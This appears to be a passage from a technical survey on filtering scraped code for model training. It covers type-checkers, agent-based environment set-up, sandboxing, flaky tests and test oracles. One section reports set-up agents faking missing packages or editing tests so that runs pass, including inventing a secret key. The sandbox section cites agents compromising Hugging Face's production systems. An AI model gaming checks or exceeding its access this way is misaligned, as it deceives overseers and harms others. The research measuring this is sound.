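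Meta's checker, Pyre, has the same limitation. *PyTy* (2024), a paper on repairing type errors, states that Pyre reports errors only in functions with at least some annotations, and cites a count of 50 annotations per 1,000 lines of Python. Some checkers, such as Google's pytype and Microsoft's Pyright, infer more types and so find more errors in unannotated code.

A type checker is more likely to reject a faulty file if the file has annotations. A type-check filter can therefore discard annotated code while keeping unannotated code with the same faults.

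A fully annotated Python program can pass type-checking and still fail when it runs. *An Enumerative Embedding of the Python Type System in ACL2s* (2025) explains that Python's type-checkers are neither sound nor complete, so they miss some real type errors and raise some false alarms. The paper gives an annotated function with a bug that neither mypy nor pytype reports. Generated test inputs that properly covered Python's floating-point numbers exposed it.

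### How many real bugs a type-checker would catch

The best-known measurement is for JavaScript. In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr estimated how many public bugs a type-checker would have caught if the developers had used one. They randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from 398 GitHub projects and restored each project to the version just before the fix. They used the fix to locate the bug, added type annotations to that part of the code by hand, and ran two type-checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript. They allowed only annotations that would also fit a correct version of the program, since a deliberately absurd annotation could make a checker reject any code.

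Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%), and together they caught 63. Of the 337 that both missed, 55% were general failures to meet the specification, or 78% counting more specific logic errors, such as a wrong condition. The next largest group was strings with the wrong content, such as a bad URL, which a checker accepts because it is still a string.

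Gao and colleagues argue that 15% understates the value of type-checking for developers, because a checker also catches many mistakes before anyone publishes them. For filtering scraped code, the figure is more likely to be too high, because the researchers knew where each bug was and wrote the annotations needed to expose it, while a filter has only the annotations already in the code.

Later studies of Python give broadly similar results. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) describes two of them. In the larger, researchers added mypy annotations to code with 400 known bugs from 210 repositories and concluded that types could have caught at least 15% of the bugs. In the other, three checkers caught 35% of bugs without added annotations, but the sample was only 40 bugs from 10 projects. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (2026) still cites the 15% figure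 for JavaScript.

Chen, Hernández López and colleagues (2024) also measured false alarms in *The Power of Types*, which makes their study the most useful for a curator. They looked at variable misuse, where a programmer writes the wrong variable name. In one example, the code has `first[1]` where the programmer meant `last[1]`. Pytype catches the error because `first` is a boolean and has no element 1. If both variables had been lists, Pytype would have found nothing wrong.

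Pytype caught about 5% of more than 2,000 real bugs of this type in unannotated Python. Only 18% of its alarms pointed to the bug, which, given the sizes of the two groups, means it flagged roughly 1.5% of the correct functions. If 10% of the functions in a scrape were wrong, about 9.7% of those left after a filter with these error rates would still be wrong.

The researchers then annotated 200 buggy and 200 correct functions by hand. Before annotation, pytype flagged three functions in each group, which is no better than chance. Afterwards, pytype flagged 30 buggy functions and three correct ones, while mypy flagged 36 buggy functions and five correct ones. Annotations therefore make a type-checker a fairly precise filter, but it still misses more than 80% of these bugs. A function cut out of its file lacks the file's imports, which can make a type-checker reject correct code. To avoid this,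 Chen and colleagues ran pytype once to find the missing packages, added imports for them, and ran it again.

### Type-checking scraped functions

In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) extracted 5 million Python functions with docstrings from the first version of The Stack. They ran Pyright and removed near-copies, functions that appeared in benchmarks, and functions with poor documentation. All the filters together left 250,000 functions, or 5%, so the figure doesn't show how many Pyright rejected.

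Pyright reports undefined names, so a correct function that calls a helper defined elsewhere in its file can fail when it is checked alone. The functions that pass will therefore tend to be self-contained, which makes them convenient examples but less typical of how people write software.

The researchers used the surviving scraped functions as a source of programming concepts, not as answers in the training data. In a step called Self-OSS-Instruct, the model they were going to train listed the concepts in each function, such as pattern matching, and wrote a new task based on them. It then wrote several solutions with tests, and the researchers kept one solution that passed its tests. Errors in the original function therefore matter much less. For example, a faulty leap-year function would contribute concepts such as "remainder" and "true-or-false result", and the new task might have nothing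 to do with calendars.

The pipeline produced 74,000 examples for Alibaba's CodeQwen1.5-7B, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's HumanEval+ score from 45.7% to 67.1%. Wei and colleagues also used the approach to make StarCoder2-Instruct. The model card for BigCode's *starcoder2-15b-instruct-v0.1* links to the intermediate dataset from every step, so researchers can examine what each filter removed.

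### What stricter languages add

Compilers for languages such as Java, Rust and Go reject code with type errors, so a project that builds has already passed a check that most Python code never gets. Stricter type-checking can catch more bugs. TypeScript 2.0 added an option that stops programmers from using a possibly missing value as if it were present. In the sample that Gao and colleagues studied, this raised the number of bugs TypeScript could detect from 38 to 60. Rust requires programmers to handle missing values explicitly, and its compiler also rejects many memory errors.

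A compiler usually needs the whole project and the right versions of its libraries. A correct Java file scraped on its own will often fail to compile because the classes it uses are in other files.

None of these checks would catch the error in the leap-year function. It scores 10 in pylint with SwallowCode's settings, and mypy and Pyright accept it. With pylint's default settings, both the faulty and correct versions score 0, because each has two statements and two missing docstrings. The checker for Lean, a language used for mathematical proofs, would reject the faulty version, but only if the programmer had first written the full calendar rule into the function's type.

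## Getting scraped code to run

Most scraped code won't start on a new machine because the packages, files or servers it expects are missing. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites one study in which only 25% of the R files in a research archive ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks didn't document the outside packages they needed. Curators used to set projects up by hand or write set-up rules that worked for a minority of them. Many now use agents, which are language models that run commands, read the errors and try again.

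### From a repository to a result

Suppose `is_leap` belongs to a small repository that prints staff rosters as Word documents. To run it, a curator first has to find out which packages it needs. Some repositories list them in a file such as `requirements.txt`, but the list may be incomplete or out of date. The import statements help, but an import name can differ from the package name. The roster code imports `docx`, which comes from a package called `python-docx`. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a repository where an earlier set-up agent, Repo2Run, lost track of the project's dependency list and installed the wrong `docx` package.

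The package versions that code needs depend on when it was written. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu et al., 2026) groups a repository's commits by calendar quarter and builds one environment per quarter, because a project's main dependencies change much more slowly than its code. Many packages also need a compiler or a system library, and each missing one may show up only after the previous one is installed. Fixed installation commands don't handle this well. *Skywork-SWE* (Zeng, Li et al., 2025) ran predefined commands on 146,568 candidate tasks from Python repositories, and 123,179 (84%) failed to install.

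The packages go into a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. Docker builds containers from images, which are stored snapshots, and a text file called a Dockerfile lists the steps for making an image. An image starts from a base, such as a minimal Linux system with Python 3.10. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads the README and configuration files to choose the base. When the agent had to start from a default image instead, its success rate on Python fell from 63.2% to 40.5%.

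The curator then needs a command to run. If the repository has tests, this is usually the test command, which is often in the scripts that run the tests after each change. Otherwise the curator looks for a main script or an example in the README. If a file only defines a function, such as `is_leap`, the curator has to write a call to it. The command may also need inputs, such as a staff list or a database address. Many command-line programs accept `--help`, which needs no input but executes very little of the code.

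Some programs, such as web servers, run until somebody stops them, so the curator sets a time limit, and usually a memory limit too. Huang and colleagues allow ten minutes per command and two hours per repository. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system from Microsoft, allows 30 minutes per command. These limits matter because set-up involves a lot of waiting. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent 19.3 minutes on the Go database frostdb before it found that its container had no Go compiler, then another 9.1 minutes on a second attempt. The paper's own system predicted the failure during the first attempt, prepared a repair in a parallel container, and finished in 11.4 minutes.

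Finally, the curator has to read the result. For a smoke test, the exit code is enough, since zero means the program finished without reporting an error. A test suite prints a log whose format varies between projects, so RepoLaunch has an agent write a small parser for each one. Log parsing was the most common cause of failure in the last stage of its pipeline, accounting for 37% to 64% of failures depending on the language.

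### Sandboxes

Scraped code may be malicious, and installing a package can run code before anyone starts the program. Huang and colleagues mention typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package under a misspelt version of a popular name so that people install it by mistake. Non-malicious code can do damage too, for example through a clean-up script that deletes a directory or a test that sends real emails, and a set of a million repositories will include some that do these things.

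A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. UnitCoder, for example, runs scraped functions in one. A container hides the host machine's files, except those the curator shares with it. Liang and colleagues share each repository as read-only and copy it into a temporary workspace when the container starts, so a program can damage only its own copy. The curator can also cap processor time and memory, withdraw administrator rights, and restrict network access to an approved list of package servers. Containers on one machine still share its operating-system kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each build at Alibaba a separate virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier.

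The set-up agent also needs to be contained. Matter cites a reported case in which agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

Strict sandboxes cause filters to reject some correct programs. For example, a program that fetches weather forecasts will fail if it can't reach the forecast server. A curator can allow network access during installation and cut it off before the program runs. This protects other people's servers, but the weather program will still fail.

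### How often automatic set-up works

Three systems from 2026 give a fair picture of what agents can do, though they count success differently.

| System | Repositories tested | What counts as success | Success rate | Model cost per repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoLaunch | 152 benchmark tasks in eight languages | Most tests pass, including those of core functions | 78.9% | About $1.70 |
| RAT | Python repositories from RATBench | Average share of tests that pass | 63.2% | $0.30 |
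| Graph2Env | 200 harder Python repositories | Test suite loads | 81.0% | About $0.31 |
| Graph2Env | The same 200 | Average share of tests that pass | 59.3% | About $0.31 |

RepoLaunch's $1.70 figure comes from a larger run that collected new tasks, where the cost ranged from $0.66 for Python to $2.68 for C and C++. Its checks seem sound, since people who reviewed 100 environments approved by its verifying agent found only two incomplete.

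RATBench, Huang and colleagues' benchmark for RAT, has over 2,500 repositories in five languages. RAT's success rate for Rust was 98.7%, but that only required the code to build. On three Python repositories, RAT got 91.5% of tests to pass in 31 minutes, and senior engineers got 89.4% in 14 minutes. Three repositories are too few to rank RAT against the engineers, but the similar pass rates suggest that the remaining failures aren't all caused by the agent.

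Graph2Env, Pan and colleagues' system, keeps a graph of everything the repository needs, from packages to databases, and marks what is already in place. It rebuilds each environment in a fresh container before accepting it. Only one of its Dockerfiles failed to build afterwards, compared with 22 from the general coding agent Claude Code. The $0.31 is an estimate based on Graph2Env's average of 1.4 million tokens at the model's input price. Pan and colleagues chose repositories that a screening agent couldn't set up in ten steps, and on these RAT got 40.4% of tests to pass (with a different model). So the choice of repositories can change a success rate by 20 percentage points or more.

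Cost varies just as much, and spending more doesn't reliably give better results. *HerAgent* (2026) reports a set-up agent that succeeded on 70.4% of a benchmark's tasks at $0.12 each, while OpenHands, a general agent running on the same model, succeeded on 46.3% at $2.20 each. *EnvAgent* (2026) tried four combinations of coding agent and model on 54 scientific repositories, and between 37% and 52% of the environments worked. The best combination cost $0.13 per repository and the most expensive cost $0.75.

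### Why set-up fails

Li and colleagues labelled 100 failed builds by hand and had a model sort the rest. The most common cause overall was running out of time or memory. It caused 61% of failed builds in C and C++ and 37% in Go, but 11% in Java. The team thinks more time and bigger machines would fix most of these. Missing or incomplete tests caused 4% to 10% of failures on Linux, needing a database or similar service caused up to 10%, and needing an API key caused less than 5%. In another 10% to 21%, the repository's own code was broken at the commit being built.

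Only the last group gives a curator reason to distrust the code. The others mostly result from problems with the curator's machine, budget or agent. The share without tests would also be much higher in an ordinary scrape, because Li and colleagues selected changes to popular projects, and most of those changes came with tests.

Services cause more trouble once the tests start running. In the environments that Graph2Env built successfully, 55.6% of the failing tests stopped with an operational error, mainly because a database or other service wasn't running. Another 21.9% stopped with a runtime error, typically because a setting was missing. An agent can solve some of these problems by starting the service. For one project that sends messages between devices, RAT identified from the project's test scripts that it needed a message server, while Repo2Run kept changing the Python packages. But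 no agent can legitimately supply a private key or a company's internal data.

### What a clean run shows

If a program finishes without an error, the packages it used were present, the names it looked up existed, and nothing on the path it took crashed. An import check can't establish all of this. According to Matter, 90% of the repositories in one evaluation passed a static check for missing imports with Pyright, but only 38% passed when the packages were imported inside the container. A clean run still doesn't show whether the output was right or whether the branches the program didn't take would work. For example, calling `is_leap(1900)` finishes without an error but returns the wrong answer.

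Even a weak smoke test needs something to run, so for repositories without tests, RAT looks for entry points and takes commands from the documentation. If it finds no entry point, it checks library versions and the directory structure and tries importing the main modules. These fallback checks are very easy to pass, and a roster program would pass all of them even if its calculations were wrong.

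To check whether these constructed tests were trivial, Huang and colleagues deleted the test files from repositories that had them. RAT still found a valid entry point in 70% of cases, so most of the smoke tests can start the program itself. The experiment doesn't measure how often a smoke test fails when the program is broken, which would require planting faults and counting how many the test detects. RAT's success rates suggest that the constructed tests are easy to pass. It scored 92.0% on Python repositories without tests, where it had to construct its own, but 50.5% on repositories that came with both tests and container files. Huang and colleagues seem right to present the constructed tests as a basic check that code can run, not a substitute for real tests.

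Agents can also make a run look clean when it isn't. Matter built four small repositories that each needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, so the tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. SetupX, another set-up agent, did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with one. In a separate trial on a real project, the agent invented a missing secret key and then edited the test to expect the matching signature. A filter that trusted these runs would accept code that had never run with its real dependency. In Matter's own simpler agent, a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem prevented this behaviour in all 16 runs.

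### Flaky tests

Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The usual causes are operations that don't wait for each other properly, several threads running at once, and tests that depend on the order in which they run. A flaky test causes a false reject if it fails when the filter runs. Suppose two of the roster project's 200 tests are flaky and each fails 5% of the time. A filter that requires every test to pass will reject the project in about 10% of runs.

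Repeated runs are the standard way to find flaky tests, and more runs find more of them. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites a dataset based on 10,000 runs of each test. Ten runs would have found about 26% of its flaky tests, 100 runs about 45%, and 1,000 runs about 67%. A curator who runs each suite two or three times will miss most flaky tests.

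Whether a flaky test behaves inconsistently also depends on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 Python tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky, up to 100 times each on different hardware. Only 62 of them (45.3%) behaved inconsistently again, and 61 passed every time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that test code often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky, and that detectors have scored well partly because their benchmarks contain shortcuts.

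For filtering, whether flaky tests change the verdict matters more than which tests are flaky. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes the common industrial practice of rerunning a failed test and accepting it if one rerun passes. In the roster example, a single rerun cuts false rejects from about 10% to 0.5%. But the fault may be in the program rather than the test. If two threads sometimes overwrite each other's results and make the output wrong in half of all runs, the program still has a 7 in 8 chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The rule then usually accepts a program with the kind of bug that is hardest to see in the code. Requiring only most of the tests to pass, as RepoLaunch does, has a similar weakness.

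### Code that runs easily is not typical code

Even a curator who never misjudged a running program would end up with a skewed dataset, because some kinds of code are much easier to run. In RATBench, RAT's success rate fell as repositories became more popular:

| GitHub stars | RAT's success rate |
|---|---|
| 11 to 100 | 69.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 61.9% |
| Over 1,000 | 59.4% |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the stricter dependencies and more intricate configuration of widely used projects. Size had a far larger effect, with a rate of 65.4% for repositories with under 500 kilobytes of code and 4.8% for those with over 5 megabytes. Popular projects have more users to report bugs, although stars don't prove that code is correct. A filter that keeps only code that runs will therefore lose a disproportionate share of code that many people have already checked.

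RepoLaunch's success rate, by contrast, held up as repositories grew and was high for the largest ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to good documentation and maintenance. They used only projects with over 1,000 stars, allowed up to 60 steps for set-up alone, compared with RAT's 30 in total, and gave each command three times as long to run. So part of the bias against large projects probably comes from limits on steps and time, and would shrink if the curator raised them.

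Other gaps will be harder to close. RAT doesn't handle projects that need a graphics processor or several cooperating containers, and Graph2Env ran out of time or steps mostly on machine-learning and multi-service repositories. The model that Chen and colleagues trained to build environments succeeded on 85% of Python tasks but 58% of those in C and C++. A training set made only of projects that can be made to run would contain many small, self-contained Python tools and relatively little database code.

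A curator can reduce the bias by recording three outcomes instead of two: the program passed, the program failed, or the curator couldn't run it. Programs in the third group can then go through static checks only, though this produces more false accepts. RAT's popularity figures cover only repositories with more than ten stars, recent activity, and a build file or tests, so they are not evidence about the neglected majority of GitHub.

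### What it would cost to run a million repositories

Published unit costs allow a rough estimate.

| Item | Unit cost | One million repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $0.30, from Huang and colleagues | $300,000 |
| Machine time for set-up | 24.3 minutes, from Huang and colleagues | 405,000 hours |
| Storage, if the curator keeps every image | 1.2 gigabytes, from Zeng and colleagues | 1.2 petabytes |

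With 1,000 containers running in parallel, set-up would take about 17 days. If a small cloud machine costs $0.20 an hour (an assumed price), machine time adds $81,000, bringing the total to about $380,000. RAT usually gets either all of a repository's tests to pass or none, so its 63.2% average means that roughly 630,000 repositories would end up with passing tests, at about $0.60 each.

Checking for flaky tests could take more machine time than set-up. If a suite takes five minutes, running each of the 630,000 suites ten times would take 525,000 hours, or another $105,000 at the same rate. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of agent. At RepoLaunch's $1.70 per repository, the model calls alone would cost $1.7 million. Li and colleagues quote $19.10 per repository for another pipeline, OpenSWE, which would raise that to $19.1 million.

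Storing the images is easier to avoid. A curator who only wants a verdict can delete each image after reading the result and keep the Dockerfile. Teams that build repository tasks need the environments again for training, but they can save a lot of space by sharing them between versions of the same project. Liang and colleagues ran 102,582 pairs of commits in 30 hours with 639 gigabytes of images, and estimate that separate images would have taken about 30.8 terabytes. Sharing would save much less across a million different repositories.

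At the same unit costs, setting up all 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 would cost about $85 million, excluding test reruns.

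## Deciding what the right output is

Once a function runs, a curator can give it inputs and collect the outputs. If `is_leap(1900)` returns true, nothing in the file, the container or the log shows that the answer should be false, so someone has to know the calendar rules to catch the error. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and they have much better tools for choosing inputs than for finding oracles. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) collected 694 publications on the subject and called the problem a bottleneck for automated testing.

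In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the hardest version of the problem, which is that people write some programs to find answers they don't already know. Plenty of scraped code is like this, such as a script that fits a curve to somebody's measurements.

Barr and colleagues treat an oracle as a function *D* that takes a test (the input and the observed output) and returns true or false. They compare it with *G*, an imaginary oracle that is always right. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle causes false accepts and an incomplete one causes false rejects. *D* may also have no verdict for some tests. For example, someone who knows only that 2023 was an ordinary year and 2024 was a leap year can judge a program's output for those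 two years but not for 1900. A filter that keeps every program with no failed tests treats a missing verdict as a pass.

### Where an oracle can come from

A project's own tests are the obvious source for the right output, since the developers presumably knew what they wanted, but many projects have no tests, and existing tests can miss many faults. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults, such as a changed comparison, in three well-known Python projects and ran the projects' own tests. The tests missed 41% of the changes in the scientific library SciPy, 46% in Qiskit, IBM's quantum-computing framework, and 84% in the data-analysis library pandas.

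Some of those changes were harmless, so the researchers gave a language model up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished the altered code from the original. Counting only the changes for which the model succeeded, the developers' tests missed at least 17% of the planted changes in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas. The rates for whole projects are probably lower, because the researchers chose code that the existing tests didn't fully cover, and in pandas they looked only at the part that reads and writes files.

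Programming contests have better oracles than almost any other source of code. The people who set a problem write hidden tests for it, and a program called the judge runs them on every submission and gives a verdict. A scraped solution marked "accepted" has therefore passed the setters' tests. The curator may get the verdicts without the tests, though, so Reflection AI had to build some of its own from cases on which several solutions agreed. The tests also cover only the mistakes that the setters thought of, and contest programs solve short puzzles, so they are very different from software such as a billing system.

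Barr and colleagues trace the idea of checking programs against each other to Davis and Weyuker, who proposed comparing a program with a second version that another team had written independently. With *k* versions, a tester can take a vote and accept an output if at least *t* of them produce it. Curators have thousands of leap-year functions to compare this way, but a vote helps only if the versions go wrong independently, and programmers copy from the same tutorials. If 200 of 300 scraped functions use `year % 4 == 0`, a majority vote will wrongly classify 1900 as a leap year.

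An earlier version of the same program can also act as the second implementation. Developers do this whenever they rerun old tests after a change. It works if the change wasn't meant to alter the program's behaviour, but a bug fix is meant to alter it.

A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know a property it must have. For example, *e*<sup>*a*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*a*</sup> = 1 for every *a*, so a tester can check an exponential function without knowing any of its values. Testers call a rule like this, which links several runs of one program, a metamorphic relation. Choosing a useful one takes knowledge too. The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so `is_leap(y)` must equal `is_leap(y + 400)`, but the faulty function satisfies this because 400 is a multiple of four. Counting the leap years in any 400 consecutive years does expose the bug, since there should be 97 and the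 function gives 100, but only somebody who knows the century rule would think of that check.

Tools can also guess properties from a program's behaviour. Daikon, for example, records a program's values as it runs and keeps the candidate rules that no run violates. A rule it guessed from `is_leap` would be wrong. People can review the guesses, but Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Java programs in which reviewers misjudged half of the incorrect ones.

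Docstrings and comments are the closest thing to a specification that most scraped code has. They are often incomplete and may be out of date, but accurate ones can be very useful. For example, the docstring of ByteDance's faulty temperature function lists the correct categories. Turning prose into expected outputs is harder. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests caught more faults when models wrote the expected outputs from natural-language descriptions, but the tests were still unreliable and people had to check them.

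### Circular tests

Without any of these, a curator can ask a language model to write the tests. Suppose the model sees the faulty `is_leap` and produces four assertions:

```python
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == True
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

The third test's expected output follows from the code, and the fourth's follows from the calendar. Models make mistakes in tests, so the curator runs all four and discards any that fail. Only the fourth fails, so the curator discards the one test that was right about 1900. The function passes the remaining tests, which execute every line, but a correct leap-year function would fail the same suite.

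Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop work this way on purpose. They run the code, record what it returns and write tests asserting that it still returns the same thing, which helps a developer check whether a later change alters the code's behaviour. A language model could do better, because its training data includes other text about calendars, but in practice its tests often follow the code too. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), an experiment on 24 Java repositories, found that model-written tests mainly captured what a program did instead of what it should do, although they had more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite's.

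Charoosaei and colleagues measured the effect in real projects. They took 145 changes that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, planted faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. The model had up to six turns to revise each test. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the original code, so each test had four possible results.

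| On the faulty code | On the original code | Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A curator who keeps only the tests that the program passes deletes the second and fourth rows. Of the remaining tests, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas assert the faulty behavior, and none reveals the fault. A better model would write more tests that reveal faults, but the curator would still delete them all, because the faulty program fails those tests by definition.

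In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test expected that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests similarly expected some kind of error.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models wrote worse tests when they were shown incorrect code. The study gave 11 models the same tasks with either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval, when the prompt contained the task description and correct code, 80.4% of the generated tests were right, meaning that a correct solution passed them. With incorrect code in the prompt, the figure fell to 57.1%. On 41 tasks from real repositories, the tests caught 13.5% of bugs when the model had seen the corrected code and 7.1% when it had seen the buggy code. Models were less easily misled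 by code they had written themselves, but this doesn't help a curator much, since most scraped code was written by someone else.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) instead varied whether models wrote tests before or after the code. Five models wrote solutions to benchmark problems, and for each problem the researchers kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest reference tests. Tests written before the code caught about 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Prompting the model to reason step by step made no difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that are hard to catch, but those are the faults a curator is worried about.

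### Writing the tests without the code

The natural remedy is to write the tests without seeing the code. Meta did this for some of Code Llama's training data. *Mastering the Craft of Data Synthesis for CodeLLMs* (Chen, Arthur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta generated the tests first and then checked generated solutions against them, producing about 14,000 examples, each with a Python problem, tests and a solution.

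A curator can hide the body of a scraped function and show the model only its name, arguments and docstring. This would probably work for `is_leap` but not for `process_batch`, because it's hard to tell from the name what the function should do.

Independent tests also often fail because the tests themselves are faulty. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about half of the tests that a model wrote from a plain prompt passed, and some of the others didn't compile. So when a test fails, the curator has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong. Under the pass-only rule, the curator always assumes it is the test. A more cautious rule is to drop the whole function, without deciding which is wrong, if several independent tests agree with each other and disagree with the code. This would remove many correct functions whose names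 or comments are misleading, so it suits a curator with code to spare.

Developers' own test suites can also contain tests that enforce faults. When Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through later versions of the three projects, between 83% and 91% still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code at the end. A developer's test caught the fault at some point in 36% of cases in SciPy but in 6% to 8% in the other two projects. This was a simulation in which nobody reviewed the generated tests. But if developers do accept such tests without reading them, a future scrape will contain them, and nothing will distinguish them from tests that somebody thought about.

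### MultiPL-T

MultiPL-T is an early and well-documented pipeline that tests scraped functions. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues described it in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023). They wanted training data for languages with little public code, such as Racket and OCaml. They planned to take good Python functions, write tests for them, have a model translate the functions, and keep the translations that passed translated versions of the tests. They started with every Python function in The Stack.

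| Step | Functions left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| All Python functions | 22,311,478 | |
| With a docstring | 5,359,051 | 24.0% |
| Type-checks and returns a value | 459,280 | 8.6% |
| No "TODO" comments, no benchmark solutions | 432,361 | 94.1% |
| At least one generated test passes | 157,767 | 36.5% |
| Tests execute at least 90% of the lines | 133,168 | 84.4% |

The paper gives the final count as 133,168 in two places and 133,668 in a third, presumably a typo. Either way, about 2.5% of the documented functions passed the filters. The researchers' group, nuprl, has a *MultiPL-T* collection on Hugging Face that includes a test-generation dataset of about 158,000 rows. That matches the count before the coverage check, so anyone who reuses the dataset may need to apply that check.

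Type-checking removed more documented functions than any other step, partly because it also excluded everything that used a package outside Python's standard library, which made the remaining functions much easier to run. The researchers then prompted StarCoder-15B to write five separate sets of tests for each function, with high randomness so that the sets would differ. They ran each test alone in a container and discarded those that failed. They kept a function if at least one test passed, and the median remaining function had seven passing tests.

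About 275,000 functions had no passing test. Some must have been broken, but the pipeline accepted only tests that compare simple values, such as numbers, text and lists. A correct function that returns a more complicated object was therefore unlikely to have a passing test. StarCoder-15B also got some expected outputs wrong.

Cassano and colleagues knew that the tests might copy a function's mistakes, but argued that the model works as a weak detector of them. In their example, a function's docstring says it counts the X's in a word, but the code counts the Y's. The model wrote some tests for X and some for Y. The X tests fail, which leaves fewer tests and, they argued, makes the function more likely to miss the 90% coverage threshold.

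The example doesn't support them very well. One of the model's tests asserts that "YYY" contains three, which is what the code returns. That one call enters the loop and takes the branch, so it executes every line. The function therefore passes the pipeline's rules with 100% coverage, and a docstring about X's goes into the training data above code that counts Y's. The coverage threshold can catch long functions with a few surviving tests, but the average function here had only about ten lines. More generally, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on buggy code does not reliably show whether the tests catch the bug.

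The faulty `is_leap` would get through just as easily if it had a docstring, as many such functions do. Pyright accepts it, any call covers its only line, and a test for 2024 is enough. The researchers generated 50 candidate translations per function (100 for OCaml) and kept those that passed all the tests. If the tests included the assertion that 1900 is a leap year, this step would discard a translation that used the docstring to add the century rule and keep one that copied the bug.

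The tests in MultiPL-T were mainly meant to check that a translation behaves like the original program, so the original is the right oracle for them. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on the resulting data clearly improved its Lua, OCaml and Racket, whereas further training on the code in The Stack barely helped and sometimes hurt. But because the tests treat whatever the original program does as correct, they don't show that the 133,168 Python functions do what they were meant to do.

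### UnitCoder

When a program fails a test, *UnitCoder* (Ma, Shao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the test and changes the program, whereas MultiPL-T throws the test away. Ma, Shao and colleagues used their pipeline to make more than 500,000 Python training examples, mostly from The Stack, in five steps.

1. A parser extracts functions, and a filter keeps those that use common packages.
2. A test generator writes a test suite for each function. The generator is Llama3-70B-Instruct, fine-tuned on the 1,140 functions and human-written tests of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that need outside libraries.
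3. A sandbox runs the function against its suite.
4. If anything fails, a "bug-fix" model receives the code, the tests and the error messages, and rewrites the function. This repeats until the tests pass or the attempts run out.
5. A "refine" model adds a docstring and comments and tidies the style.

In the finished examples, the prompt is the imports, the function signature and the docstring, and the answer is the function body. After the code passes its tests, a model is given the code and writes the docstring.

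One of the paper's code samples shows how a guess can become a specification. The function `get_var` computes a variance by dividing by *n*, the number of values, and its refined docstring gives 2.0 as the result for the numbers 1 to 5. That is the correct variance for a whole population, but the usual estimate from a sample divides by *n* − 1 and gives 2.5. The original author may have wanted either one, but the docstring now documents 2.0 as the correct output.

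Ma and colleagues tested what each stage contributed by fine-tuning the model InternLM2.5-7B on different data. "General data" is an existing set of coding instructions that they mixed in. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training data | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.9 | 10.1 | 65.2 | 60.3 |
| General data | 29.4 | 7.4 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
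| General data and untested functions | 31.1 | 6.1 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| General data and functions that pass, after repair if needed | 35.2 | 13.5 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| General data and the same functions, restyled | 39.3 | 17.6 | 67.1 | 66.2 |

Testing and repair raised the BigCodeBench score by 4.1 points over the untested functions, and restyling added another 4.1. On HumanEval and MBPP, testing and repair made almost no difference (+0.6 and −1.2 points), while restyling added about five points to each. Fujii and colleagues saw a similar pattern with SwallowCode, where rewriting helped far more than filtering.

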